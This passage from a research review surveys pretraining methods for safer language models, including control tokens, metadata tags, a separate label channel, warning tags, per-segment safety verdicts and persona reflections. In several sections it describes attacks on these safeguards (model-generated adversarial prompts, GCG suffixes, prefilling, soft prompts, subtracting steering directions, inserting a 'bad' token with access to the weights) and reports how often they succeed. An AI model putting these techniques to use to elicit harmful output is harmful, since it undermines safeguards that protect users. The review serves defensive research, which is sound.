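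The gap between conditional training and filtering is also small, at 0.4 points on toxicity and 1.1 on personal information, with standard deviations of roughly half a point to a point. Korbak and colleagues kept unwanted text in training partly so that the model could learn useful representations from it, but the benefit is hard to see on GLUE. None of the eight GLUE tasks tests toxicity recognition, where one would expect the benefit to appear.

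Conditional training was slightly better than ordinary training at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse at writing working programs. All five methods did worse than ordinary training when a model had 10 attempts at each programming problem, and only filtering caught up when it had 100. Conditional training did no better on these problems than filtering, RWR or AWR.

In these experiments, filtering also worked on whole documents, while conditional training worked on smaller pieces. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis that includes the experiments, calls this an "unfortunate mismatch". Filtering individual sentences would have needed further changes so that the model could still write complete documents. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of conditional training's advantage comes from keeping the bad text and how much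 from judging it sentence by sentence.

### Adversarial prompts

Because unprompted text is an easy test, Korbak and colleagues also used another language model, InstructGPT, to search for prompts that would bring out bad behaviour. In each of ten rounds, InstructGPT was given four earlier prompts, with the most effective ones more likely to be chosen, and wrote 20 new ones. The target model then completed each prompt 512 times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

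Conditional training and filtering resisted the attack best across the three tasks. On toxicity and personal information, the conditionally trained model's average score after ten rounds was as little as a tenth of the ordinary model's. Unlikelihood training produced by far the most robust model on toxicity, but that model was very inaccurate at predicting the last word of a passage. On personal information, unlikelihood training produced the least robust model. No method stopped the attack, and scores were still rising after the tenth round.

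Results on the worst prompts are less favourable than the averages. On toxicity, the most effective prompt against the ordinary model drew responses averaging 0.96, against 0.16 for the conditionally trained model and 0.008 for the unlikelihood one. On personal information, the worst prompt for the conditionally trained model drew 0.058 items per character, or one about every 17 characters, against 0.036 for the ordinary model's worst prompt. The conditionally trained model's worst prompt was a list of made-up email addresses, which the model continued because the pattern was strong enough to override the "good" token placed before it.

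### A strict threshold and a few unmarked sentences

For toxicity, only about the safest 5% of sentences got the "good" token, Korbak and colleagues explained in the online discussion of the work. The rest got "bad", though most of them contained nothing offensive. For personal information and code, a single detected item or violation was enough to make a segment "bad".

Marking can afford such a threshold because it throws nothing away. The filter kept the best-scoring 25% of documents and went through them about four times. Had it kept only 5%, the model would have trained on roughly 166 million distinct tokens, 20 times over. The conditionally trained model read all 3.32 billion, and learned from the marks which small part of them to imitate. Korbak describes the result using Bayes' rule:

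p(text | good) = p(text) · p(good | text) / p(good)

If 5% of sentences are good, a sentence that the scorer would certainly pass is 20 times as likely with the "good" token as in ordinary text. Sentences that the scorer would reject become impossible, at least for a model that has learned the rule perfectly.

Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences without control tokens. This brought the model slightly closer to GPT-3, with a negligible increase in unwanted output. They conjecture that text without control tokens, such as GPT-3's, is unfamiliar to a model trained only on text that has them.

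The loss formula suggests one way this could happen. Because the model learns to predict the control tokens, it gives them a high probability at the start of each sentence. If 1% of sentences are unmarked, it should give ordinary words about 1% of the probability there. The loss on an ordinary first word is then at least about 4.6 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.01), however predictable the word is. If every sentence were marked, the model would give ordinary words almost no probability there, and the loss would be much higher.

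When generating text, the model would also insert control tokens, including "bad" ones, unless prevented. For toxicity and personal information, the researchers gave it one "good" token at the start and then set the probability of both control tokens to zero. Later sentences therefore had no control token of their own, so the initial "good" token had to influence them from a distance. For code, the researchers blocked only the "bad" token, let the model write "good" before each new line, and deleted those tokens afterwards.

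### Marking from the start or only near the end

Developers usually deal with unwanted behaviour after pretraining. To compare this with using the five objectives from the start, Korbak and colleagues took models that had completed 50% or 90% of ordinary training and switched them to each objective for the remainder. The data and its order stayed the same.

Conditional training from the start always gave cleaner output than switching to it later. On personal information, where lower is better, it scored 0.0013, against 0.0018 for a model that switched halfway and 0.0023 for one that switched for the last 10%. After ten rounds of adversarial prompting, the model trained this way from the start produced output about as bad as a late-switching model's after one round. Even 10% is large compared with the fine-tuning budgets the researchers cite, which are between 0.1% and 1.6% of pretraining.

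They suggest that learning good behaviour may be easier than forgetting bad behaviour, which they call the Fresh Start Hypothesis, but admit they have no strong evidence for it. The models that started early also saw two to ten times as much marked text, which could explain the gap even if timing doesn't matter. The late-switching models also had to learn two new tokens, and both their output and their general ability got noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens after the switch, almost a third of the shorter run. When Tice and colleagues later added documents about well-behaved AI, they found a much smaller advantage for starting early, measured after post-training.

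The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers most often use, in which a model writes responses and a scorer rewards the better ones. Korbak and colleagues tried a form of this method but dropped it because its results were not competitive. They expect conditional training to reduce how much reinforcement learning from human feedback a developer needs to build an assistant, but not to replace it.

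### What remains under the "bad" token

A model trained this way learns to write toxic text as well as clean text, and the "bad" token makes the toxic text easy to elicit. Korbak and colleagues confirmed in the discussion that their models tend to produce toxic text after that token, though not always, because it also preceded many harmless sentences in training. They had not systematically compared what the models could do under each token.

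The adversarial tests don't settle how serious this is. In each, the researchers put "good" before the attacker's prompt and prevented the model from writing "bad". This setup is reasonably close to a chatbot on a company's own servers, where users type ordinary words and the company controls the special tokens, but someone who has downloaded the weights can insert either token.

Two suggestions in the discussion were to delete the "bad" token before release, so that an attacker would have to rediscover the internal representation it stood for, and to block that representation's direction in the model's internal activity. Korbak and colleagues tested neither, and they did not measure how much further training on toxic text it would take to bring the behaviour back. Post-training safeguards wore off quickly in *Deep Ignorance*, so deleting one token would probably not help much.

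This may not matter for insults, which anyone can write without a model's help, but it matters a great deal for instructions that an attacker could not otherwise obtain. The strict threshold doesn't help with those instructions, because the model learns from the sentences that score above it and from those that score below it.

Korbak and colleagues report that Google's PaLM 2 later got good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining data. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two tokens with 844 features describing each segment. These features reach the model through a separate channel that the text cannot change.

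## Tagging documents and segments with what they contain

Korbak and colleagues' control tokens mark text only as good or bad, so the developer has to decide what counts as bad before pretraining begins. If tags instead describe the text, for example by naming its source or topic, the developer can decide after training which kind of text the model should produce. Most experiments with descriptive tags attach one tag to each document and aim mainly to speed up training. They are still relevant to safety, because a model that has learned what kind of text goes with each tag will write differently when the tag changes.

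### One web address per document

In 2019, Keskar and colleagues trained a model called CTRL on documents that each began with a control code, such as the name of the website or forum the text came from. Putting a code before a prompt then steered the model toward that kind of text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, applied the idea to general-purpose pretraining in a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document opens with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The loss excludes this line, so the model sees the tag as context but isn't trained to predict it. For the last 10%, the documents have no tags.

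The final phase is there because users will mostly give the model text without tags. The table shows average scores on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, all given without tags. The models tested have 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on 160 billion tokens.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| No tags | 55.7 |
| Tags on every document | 50.3 |
| Tags on 90% of documents, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
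| Tags for the first 90% of training, then none | 56.7 |

A model trained on 240 billion untagged tokens also scored 56.7, so MeCo reached the same score with a third less data. Replacing each address with a random string did not change the average. The benefit therefore seems to come from marking which documents belong together, regardless of the text in the tag.

Gao and colleagues measured harmful output by having each model write 4,096 texts with no prompt and scoring them with Detoxify, as Korbak and colleagues had done. They then repeated the test with the Wikipedia address in front of each text. The address cut the MeCo model's average toxicity several-fold. It also lowered the toxicity of a model trained without tags, but by less.

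This is a mild test, since no one was trying to elicit toxic text. The Wikipedia tag also steers the model toward text that resembles an encyclopedia in subject and tone, which a developer who wants a polite chatbot may not want. Tags can also steer a model toward undesirable output. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site in front of the question and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues did not measure toxicity under the 4chan tag, but any user who can add a web address to the prompt can use it to request text like 4chan's.

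### How detailed a tag has to be

Web addresses need no extra labelling because the collections already record them, but other tags are possible. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of tag on models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The tags included quality scores, which came from an automatic rating of how educational each page was.

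| Tag before each document | Distinct values | Average score | Tokens needed to match the untagged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 | 100 billion |
| Full web address | very many | 47.7 | 60 billion |
| Quality, as a whole number | 3 | 46.6 | no speed-up |
| Quality, to one decimal place | about 26 | 47.3 | 60 billion |
| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 576 | 46.7 | no speed-up |
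| Topic and format, in free wording | unlimited | 47.3 | 80 billion |

They conclude that only fine-grained tags speed up training. "Fine-grained" here means that the tag gives more detail, and every tag in the table still describes a whole document. The number of distinct values can't fully explain which tags helped, because 26 quality levels did and 576 combinations of topic and format did not.

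Part of the gain may not come from the information in the tags. In another run, Fan and colleagues put the same five new tokens before most of the training text, so the tokens carried no information about what followed. That model scored 47.1, 0.4 points above the untagged one, while adding the web address raised the score by a full point. The model attended to the five tokens differently depending on the document's quality, so it had apparently learned to use them to track quality on its own.

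These gains are small and depend on the set-up. An earlier study by the same group, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), tried MeCo's schedule and got an average of 46.7, no better than ordinary training. Its data, model and testing software all differed from those of Gao and colleagues. In that study, mixing tagged and untagged documents throughout training did work when the tag was a web address.

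*Beyond URLs* also covers tags placed after the document. The model then learns to predict the tag from the text, so the tag is a target instead of context. Free-wording topics and whole-number quality scores both helped, and models trained with them matched the untagged model after 80 billion tokens. More detailed quality scores did not help, although the model learned to predict them accurately. The researchers suspect that it became too specialised in judging quality. A tag at the end may teach a model to recognise a property, but it doesn't give the developer a tag to put before a prompt.

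### What the model no longer has to infer

Castillo and colleagues explain the effect of a tag with an equation. Let c be the text so far, x the next token, and f a property of the document, such as its source. A model that sees no tag has to average over the possible properties:

p(x | c) = Σ_f p(x | c, f) · p(f | c)

The first factor is the model's prediction given the property and the text so far. The second is the probability of the property given the text so far. When the tag is in the context, the model predicts p(x | c, f) directly, without the second factor.

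Suppose a model is trained only on Wikipedia and Reddit, and that a certain insult has a probability of 0.1% as the next word on a Wikipedia page and 5% on Reddit (the numbers are invented). After a neutral opening, the model assigns a 10% chance to the source being Reddit, so it gives the insult a probability of 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%. A few rude sentences raise the chance of Reddit to 90%, and the insult's probability rises to 4.5%. Whoever writes the context controls the model's estimate of the source, which is one reason hostile prompts work. If a tag establishes that the source is Wikipedia, the insult's probability stays at 0.1% in both cases.

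The actual protection is weaker, because the first factor also depends on c. Even a Wikipedia page that has just quoted three insults is more likely to contain another. The list of email addresses overrode Korbak and colleagues' "good" token in the same way.

A developer can also exaggerate a tag's effect. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi ran their models with and without the tag and combined the two predictions:

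p(x | c) · [ p(x | c, f) / p(x | c) ]^γ

When γ is 1, this is the ordinary tagged prediction, and larger values push further in the same direction. In the example with the neutral opening, a γ of 1.5 would lower the insult's probability from 0.1% to about 0.04%, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. They found topic and format tags effective for steering, even though the same tags had not sped up training.

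### When the prompt is too short to reveal the property

When a model can read a property from a tag, it gets less practice inferring it. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, measured this with artificial languages, where they knew the exact property behind every text. Each string of symbols came from one of 32 grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. A tag gave the first choice, the first three or all five. Half of the training strings had blanks in place of the tag.

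In the test, the models received the start of a string without a tag and had to complete it. The table gives the share of completions that followed the rules.

| Choices named by the tag in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

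Given five tokens of context, the models trained on detailed tags failed almost completely. By 25 tokens they had caught up, and the model trained on three-choice tags did somewhat better than the model trained without tags. Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same two factors. Tags make it easier to learn p(x | c, f), but they also make the model worse at estimating p(f | c), which matters most when the context contains few clues. To check this, they trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal activity. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models whose training tags named three or five choices.

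This explanation doesn't fit well with the next-token losses measured without tags, which were almost equal across all the models at every position checked, including the fifth token. A model with no information about the grammar should predict worse there. The discrepancy may be partly because the loss is measured on correct strings, while a model writing its own completion builds on its own mistakes.

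The pattern appears in real text in a milder form. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the model trained with web addresses beat the ordinarily trained model by 1.1 points when five worked examples preceded each question, but by only 0.2 points without examples. The longer prompt gives the model more evidence about what kind of text it is reading.

A developer can avoid the problem by always supplying the tag. But if the tag is ordinary text in the prompt, the rest of the prompt can weaken its effect, especially if an attacker has written text to override it.

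### Labels that the text cannot overwrite

Castillo and colleagues took the tags out of the text. Their models, Mancelle-3B and Mancelle-400M, each have a decoder that reads and predicts text like any other language model, and an encoder that reads only labels. Every layer of the decoder can draw on the encoder's output. The encoder receives nothing from the decoder, so the text can't change how the encoder represents a label.

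The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable subject or style. Castillo and colleagues used one with 65,536 features, built for the open model Gemma 3 4B. They discarded features that were unclear, very rare or present nearly everywhere, grouped the rest by meaning, and selected the groups that best covered their data. For Mancelle-3B this left 844 groups, or units. The vocabulary is this large so that the developer need not choose in advance which properties will matter.

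To label a document, they cut it into segments of about 256 tokens and ran each segment through Gemma separately. A unit counts as active if any of its features responds to any token in the segment. About 100 units are active in a typical segment. The encoder receives a random number of the strongest ones, about 12 on average, along with some units marked as absent.

The 1,000-token article about the chemical plant would make roughly four segments, and its 40 hazardous tokens would fall into the second, together with 216 benign ones. Those 40 tokens would be enough to activate a unit for chemical weapons, if one existed. But the units cover what is common on educational web pages, so a rare hazard may not have its own unit, and on some training passes an active unit would not be selected. The label unit and the action unit are both smaller than a document but about ten times as long as a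 sentence.

The decoder sees a segment's labels before it predicts the segment's first token. This is a deliberate leak, since the labels contain information about text that the decoder has not yet read. If Y is the next segment, C the text before it and F the labels, the most that the labels can lower the loss on the segment is

I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about Y. The larger this quantity, the more the decoder gains by relying on the labels. To increase it, the researchers spliced the training documents. They cut 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffled what came after the cuts, so that a page on gardening might continue as a page on tax law. The earlier text no longer helps much at such a point, but the labels do. At spliced boundaries, the units marked as absent include those that the original continuation would have activated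 most strongly.

When the model writes, the next segment does not exist yet, so it cannot be labeled. The model is therefore also trained to predict each segment's labels from the preceding text. These predictions give the decoder no new information, so the trained model writes no more accurately than its context allows. The model still learns to follow the labels, however, so a developer can steer its output by replacing the predicted ones.

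### Steering the 3B model and attacking it

Castillo and colleagues tested steering on 100 concepts, such as rental services or loans and mortgages, each paired with ten unrelated instructions. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, how well it addressed the instruction and how fluent it was. When Mancelle-3B was steered toward loans and asked why Kobe beef is so expensive, it explained the price in terms of credit risk and "liquidity premiums".

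The researchers compared Mancelle-3B with Pythia-2.8B, an older open model of similar size. They trained one version of Pythia to follow a written instruction naming the concept, and another to follow a prompt listing up to four of Mancelle's units with a strength for each. Both versions trained on the same steered conversations as Mancelle-3B. The researchers also tested ordinary prompting on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a stronger model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens.

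They then attacked each method on 50 concepts, trying to remove the concept from the reply by adding something to the end of the instruction. In the first attack, a language model proposed up to eight written additions. In the second, a small model trained for 40 steps to write better ones. The third attack added a soft prompt, made of four input vectors instead of words. The attacker adjusted these vectors directly, which requires access to the model's weights. The second attack counted as breaking a concept if the concept score fell by at least half a point without a similar fall in fluency.

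| Model and method | Concept score | Fluency | Concept score kept, written additions | Concepts broken, trained attacker | Concept score kept, soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, labels fitted to examples | 1.31 | 0.97 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Mancelle-3B, labels from a one-sentence description | 1.14 | 0.93 | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia, concept in the prompt | 1.61 | 1.08 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
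| Pythia, list of units in the prompt | 1.13 | 1.06 | 73% | 11 of 33 | 36% |
| Qwen, ordinary prompt | 1.19 | 1.57 | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |

The Pythia version with the concept in its prompt steered more strongly than Mancelle-3B, and its concept score was still higher after the written additions, at 1.41 against 1.23. Mancelle's lead over Qwen was within the noise, and its replies were much less fluent. Its advantage was that it kept its steering under the two stronger attacks. Castillo and colleagues think the comparison favors this version of Pythia, because it received concepts in the same form in training and testing, while Mancelle trained on labels taken from the reply itself.

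The steering also works only near full strength. The concept score was 0.27 at strength 0, 0.37 at strength 3 and 1.31 at the maximum strength of 6. All the attacks on Mancelle-3B used strength 6, where the chosen concept fixes the labels completely. We therefore learn little from these tests about an attack on the labels that the model predicts for itself, which the researchers acknowledge as a possible weakness.

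An attacker with access to the model's internals can bypass the separate channel. When the soft-prompt attack could also adjust the extra input vectors that feed into 14 of Mancelle's layers, only 28% of the concept score remained. Subtracting the concept's direction from the model's internal activity removed up to 39% of the score while keeping fluency at or above 80% of its original level. The same attack removed 11% of prompted Qwen's score. Someone with the weights would not need these attacks, because they could set the labels themselves.

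### A matched comparison, and the costs

Mancelle-3B and Pythia differ in pretraining data as well as design, so for a closer comparison Castillo and colleagues trained Mancelle-400M and an ordinary model of almost the same size with the same source documents, number of training steps and post-training data. Mancelle-400M reached a concept score of 1.51 and a fluency of 0.85. The ordinary model reached a concept score of 0.76 and a fluency of 0.89 when prompted, and 0.93 and 0.98 when trained separately for each concept. After the attacks, Mancelle-400M still had concept scores between 1.25 and 1.50, while no method used on the ordinary model ended above 0.83. Those methods kept about as large a share of their scores as Mancelle-400M did, but from lower starting scores.

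The ordinary model was at a disadvantage because its post-training data included the steered conversations, in which replies follow randomly chosen themes, without the theme labels that Mancelle received. This may have taught it to drift off topic for no visible reason, making it worse at following prompts.

The same comparison shows a substantial loss of ability. The table gives scores after post-training. The combined score is the average of six tests, adjusted so that random guessing gives zero.

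| Model | Combined score | MMLU | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | 0.317 | 35.0% | 14.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.338 | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| Mancelle-400M | 0.154 | 20.8% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary model, 399 million parameters | 0.221 | 30.0% | 10.4% |
| Ordinary model, 286 million parameters | 0.213 | 29.0% | 11.0% |

Castillo and colleagues attribute the small gap at 3B to repeated data, since Mancelle-3B went through its 54 billion tokens of text nearly ten times. This doesn't explain the larger gap at 400M, where the ordinary models trained on much the same documents. A smaller decoder doesn't explain it either, because the 286-million-parameter model, which has the same decoder as Mancelle-400M but no encoder, also outperformed Mancelle-400M. Mancelle may come to depend on accurate labels and do worse when it has to predict them. Supplying the true labels raised the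 3B model's scores, but this is weak evidence for that explanation, because true labels partly reveal the answer.

Labelling also takes a lot of computation because every segment has to pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. It took 5 to 10% of the computing budget for Mancelle-3B, and would take about half as much computation as pretraining if each text appeared only once in the pretraining run. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1%.

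For safety, steering away from a subject would be more useful than steering toward it. Reversing the labels for a concept did this effectively. Describing in words what to avoid steered toward it instead, because the system that translates descriptions into labels picked up the unwanted subject and ignored the negation. The steering concepts described in the work are harmless, such as electrical circuits and database operations, so we can't tell from the results whether the labels could suppress toxic text or hazardous instructions. As with the "bad" token, anyone who controls the labels can still access any hazardous knowledge the data contains.

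### Segment labels or a separate channel

Mancelle's resistance to attack could come from its labels, from the separate channel or from having both throughout pretraining. The ordinary 400M models had neither labels nor a channel, so comparing Mancelle with them can't show which of the three is responsible. In another pair of 400M runs, splicing alone increased steering at full strength by 12%.

The Pythia version that reads units from its prompt offers the best clue to where the resistance to attack comes from. Castillo and colleagues chose those units by matching their descriptions to the concept. When they chose Mancelle-3B's labels the same way, with no further fitting, Mancelle-3B had a concept score of 1.10, against 1.13 for Pythia, and gave less fluent replies. Without an attacker, then, the labels worked about as well in a prompt, even though Pythia had learned them only in post-training.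 Under attack, Pythia lost far more than the two Mancelle methods in the table. This suggests that the resistance comes from the channel or the early training rather than from the labels alone.

Training two more models would separate the explanations. One would be pretrained with the same labels written into the text before each segment, to show what the channel adds. The other would keep the encoder but use one set of labels per document, to show what labeling each segment adds.

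The existing tests were unlikely to show a benefit from segments. In post-training, the segments shrank to about 64 tokens and the test replies stopped at 128, so each reply contained about two segments. The concept also stayed the same throughout each reply, so a single label for the whole reply might have worked just as well. Segment labels should matter most when a long text changes partway through, as the chemical-plant article does at token 401. Korbak and colleagues' brief comparison of marked segments with marked documents is still the more direct evidence on the choice of unit.

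## Writing warnings and reflections into documents

A descriptive tag helps only if someone supplies it each time the model writes. Developers can also put comments inside the training documents, so that the model learns to produce them itself. This trains the model to assess text as it reads, and it may continue to do so as it writes. Three projects have tried this while leaving harmful text in the training data. *Safety Pretraining* scatters a warning tag through unsafe text, *Beyond Safe Data* adds a safety verdict after each short segment, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* inserts a brief moral reflection at one point in a document.

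In all three methods, the model learns to predict the comments as well as the harmful text around them. The methods differ in how much text a comment covers and in whether the model conditions on the comment when predicting the rest of the document.

| | Warning tag | Verdict | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text it refers to | the whole training example | the segment before it, up to 100 words | the document up to that point |
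| Position | random, 5% of positions | after every segment | one random point |
| Visible to later text | yes | yes | no |
| Use when the model writes | a search method avoids it | the model stops after "unsafe" | none directly |

### A tag for the decoder to avoid

The tag in *Safety Pretraining* is one of several changes to the data. The researchers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' scores. A language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 to make it safer. In one example, the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. From text that scored 4 or 5, the researchers generated dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then articles explaining the ethics of such requests.

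They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all similar post-training, including refusal examples. They then trained them further on school mathematics problems, because even harmless training of this kind tends to weaken refusals. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
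| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus articles on ethics | 20.0% |
| Plus the warning tag | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. The researchers think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The result is compatible with the success of filtering against hazardous biology, because the requests used to test safety here mostly measure willingness to help, not knowledge. Average scores on nine ability benchmarks stayed between 42.7% and 43.5% as the training data changed.

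The tag made a large difference only when it was in the pretraining data. When the researchers introduced it during instruction tuning instead, the model answered about 30% of harmful requests. Tagging 5% of positions worked better than tagging 3% or 10%.

Random placement makes the tag a label for the whole example. In the 1,000-token chemical-plant article, about 50 tags would appear, and on average only two of them would fall inside the 40-token hazardous passage. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would give the tag this probability at every position:

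p(tag | text so far) = 0.05 × p(example is unsafe | text so far)

The absence of tags is also evidence, because an unsafe example has only a 0.6% chance (0.95 to the power of 100) of going 100 tokens without a tag. An ideal model would therefore treat a long untagged prompt as probably safe, even if its content suggested otherwise.

The search method, SafeBeam, partly avoids this problem because it only compares probabilities. It keeps several candidate continuations and checks how probable the model considers the tag as the next token of each. It then discards the half where the tag is most probable and keeps the likeliest of the remaining continuations. Because it always discards half, it rejects some candidates even when all are harmless and keeps some even when all are harmful. *Beyond Safe Data* also criticises the random placement, since a tag may come before the unsafe passage it should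 mark. It reports that the tag is much less effective without SafeBeam.

### Safe text first, interventions later

*Safety Pretraining* used its interventions from the beginning of training. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested introducing them later, with the same kinds of data and the same model size. They trained three models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, then added the rewritten text, refusals and tags. They trained a fourth model on safe text alone throughout.

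The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest models before post-training, and training only on safe text produced the least safe. After the further training on mathematics, starting at 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best in both tests. Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, which the model takes long training to learn. In support of this, they found that a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when the tags had been there from the start.

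The pattern changed under GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request so that the model complies. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted best. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference.

A later start also means less safety data, so the experiment doesn't isolate timing. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity can't be the whole explanation, because more of this data did not consistently make the models safer. More of it did seem to improve their knowledge. Average ability varied little, from 35.6% to 37.2%, but on a trivia test the model that started at 0% scored 12.7%, compared with 5.8% for the one that started at 60% and 6.0% for the one trained only on safe text.

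### Unsafe answers learned from safe text

Filtering and rewriting both aim for training data with nothing unsafe in it. *Beyond Safe Data* tests whether such data would be enough, using an artificial world of invented drugs and health outcomes. The statement that drug B leads to heart failure counts as safe, since a patient might need to know it. The reverse statement, that to cause heart failure one can use drug B, counts as harmful because a poisoner could use it to choose a drug. Reverse statements about good outcomes count as safe.

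They trained small models, with 135 million parameters, on about 2.5 billion tokens of such statements, and then trained them to refuse harmful questions. They attacked the models by prefilling, which means writing the first word of the model's answer for it, and by training them further on harmless reverse questions.

| Pretraining data | Harmful answers after prefilling | Harmful answers after further training |
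|---|---|---|
| Harmful reverse statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful reverse statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Every mention of a bad outcome removed | near 0% | near 0% |
| Harmful reverse statements removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The models had learned that drug B causes heart failure and, from harmless examples, how to reverse such a statement, and they combined the two. Removing every mention of bad outcomes prevented this, but accuracy on permitted questions dropped from 73% to 54%. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because some permitted questions are about side effects. The model with verdicts scored 75% on the permitted questions.

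In this world, a smaller unit wouldn't help a filter, because the same fact is both useful and harmful. The biology blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues resembles the third row. The experiment is less relevant to hazards that consist of a separate recipe, which a filter can remove without affecting much else.

### A verdict after every segment

For real text, the researchers divided each document at sentence boundaries into segments of at most 100 words, and a small safety classifier assigned each segment a verdict. They put the token that normally ends a document after each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages marked with these verdicts. In post-training, they added verdicts to the assistant's replies, starting each reply with a verdict on the user's prompt.

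A verdict can only come after the text it applies to. The 40-token passage in the chemical-plant article would fit inside one segment, so a model could write the entire instruction before judging it unsafe. The early verdict on the prompt reduces this risk, and a company running the model could hold back each segment until its verdict appears. In the examples of successful defence against prefilling, the model wrote a few more words or half a sentence before stopping.

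The researchers tested separately how much each training stage contributed. They attacked the models with GCG on two sets of harmful requests and with prefilling on a third, and the table gives the share of requests that drew unsafe answers.

| Stages with verdicts | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 36% | 64% |
| Pretraining only | 22% | 60% | 65% |
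| Post-training only | 5% | 7% | 18% |
| Both | 3% | 2% | 7% |

Adding verdicts only to pretraining had no benefit, and most of the improvement came from post-training. But adding them to both stages removed between 41% and 79% of the unsafe answers that remained when only post-training had verdicts. It also raised the share of unsafe responses that the model recognised from 80% to 91%, while precision fell from 98% to 95%. Among models with verdicts only in post-training, which ranged from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, larger models were better at recognising unsafe responses. The researchers therefore suggest that a large model might need verdicts in only the later part of pretraining.

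They also varied segment length, which gives one of the few direct comparisons of the same action on units of different sizes. These models had 360 million parameters and trained on 25 billion tokens. The figures are again shares of unsafe answers.

| Longest segment | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 4.4% | 0.7% | 21.2% |
| 200 words | 29.8% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
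| 300 words | 24.2% | 30.7% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 words | 6.4% | 23.8% | 33.0% |

The shortest segments gave the best result on every attack, but results for the longer ones showed no steady trend. Shorter segments have more precise labels, but they also give the model more verdicts to practise on and more chances to stop in the middle of an answer. With segments of 1,000 words, a model would usually finish its answer before judging it. The advantage of short segments could come from these frequent checks during generation rather than from more precise labels.

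### Reflections in the assistant's voice

A model normally acquires its role as an assistant in post-training, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* introduces the assistant's values during pretraining. The researchers wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, wellbeing and the use of power. For about 10% of documents, a language model read the text up to a random point and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, citing relevant articles of the constitution. The researchers inserted the reflection at that point, after a special marker that later also opens the assistant's replies.

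The random point rarely falls in the first fifth of a document and is equally likely to be anywhere after that. In the chemical-plant article, it would come before the hazardous passage about a third of the time. The reflection would then cover only the harmless opening, because the model that writes it is given only the text before that point.

The model uses the document as context for the reflection, but the researchers prevented it from using the reflection as context for the rest of the document. They also adjusted the position numbers of the later tokens as if the reflection weren't there. Unlike the tag in *Safety Pretraining*, a reflection therefore can't serve as a warning about the text that follows it.

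The researchers trained several versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. One had reflections from the start. Another had none until midtraining, the final stage of pretraining, when it saw the annotated documents again, now with their reflections, and the loss covered only the reflections. Both versions trained on the same reflections and the same document text. A third had reflections at both times. For comparison, there was also an untreated model and a filtered one, trained with zero weight on documents that scored 3 or more for harm. All the models received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations written in the voice of the reflections.

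The main test describes a situation and offers four actions, only one of which complies with the constitution. The model trained with reflections from the start chose correctly 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the untreated model. A second test presents a dilemma with two possible actions and measures how often the model picks a risky one, such as deceiving someone. The table shows the advantage of reflections from the start, in percentage points, at this scale and for 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens.

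| Advantage of reflections from the start | 1.7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Over untreated, hard constitution questions | 6 | 18 |
| Over midtraining, hard constitution questions | 7 | 14 |
| Over untreated, avoiding risky choices | 2 | 18 |
| Over midtraining, avoiding risky choices | 4 | 19 |

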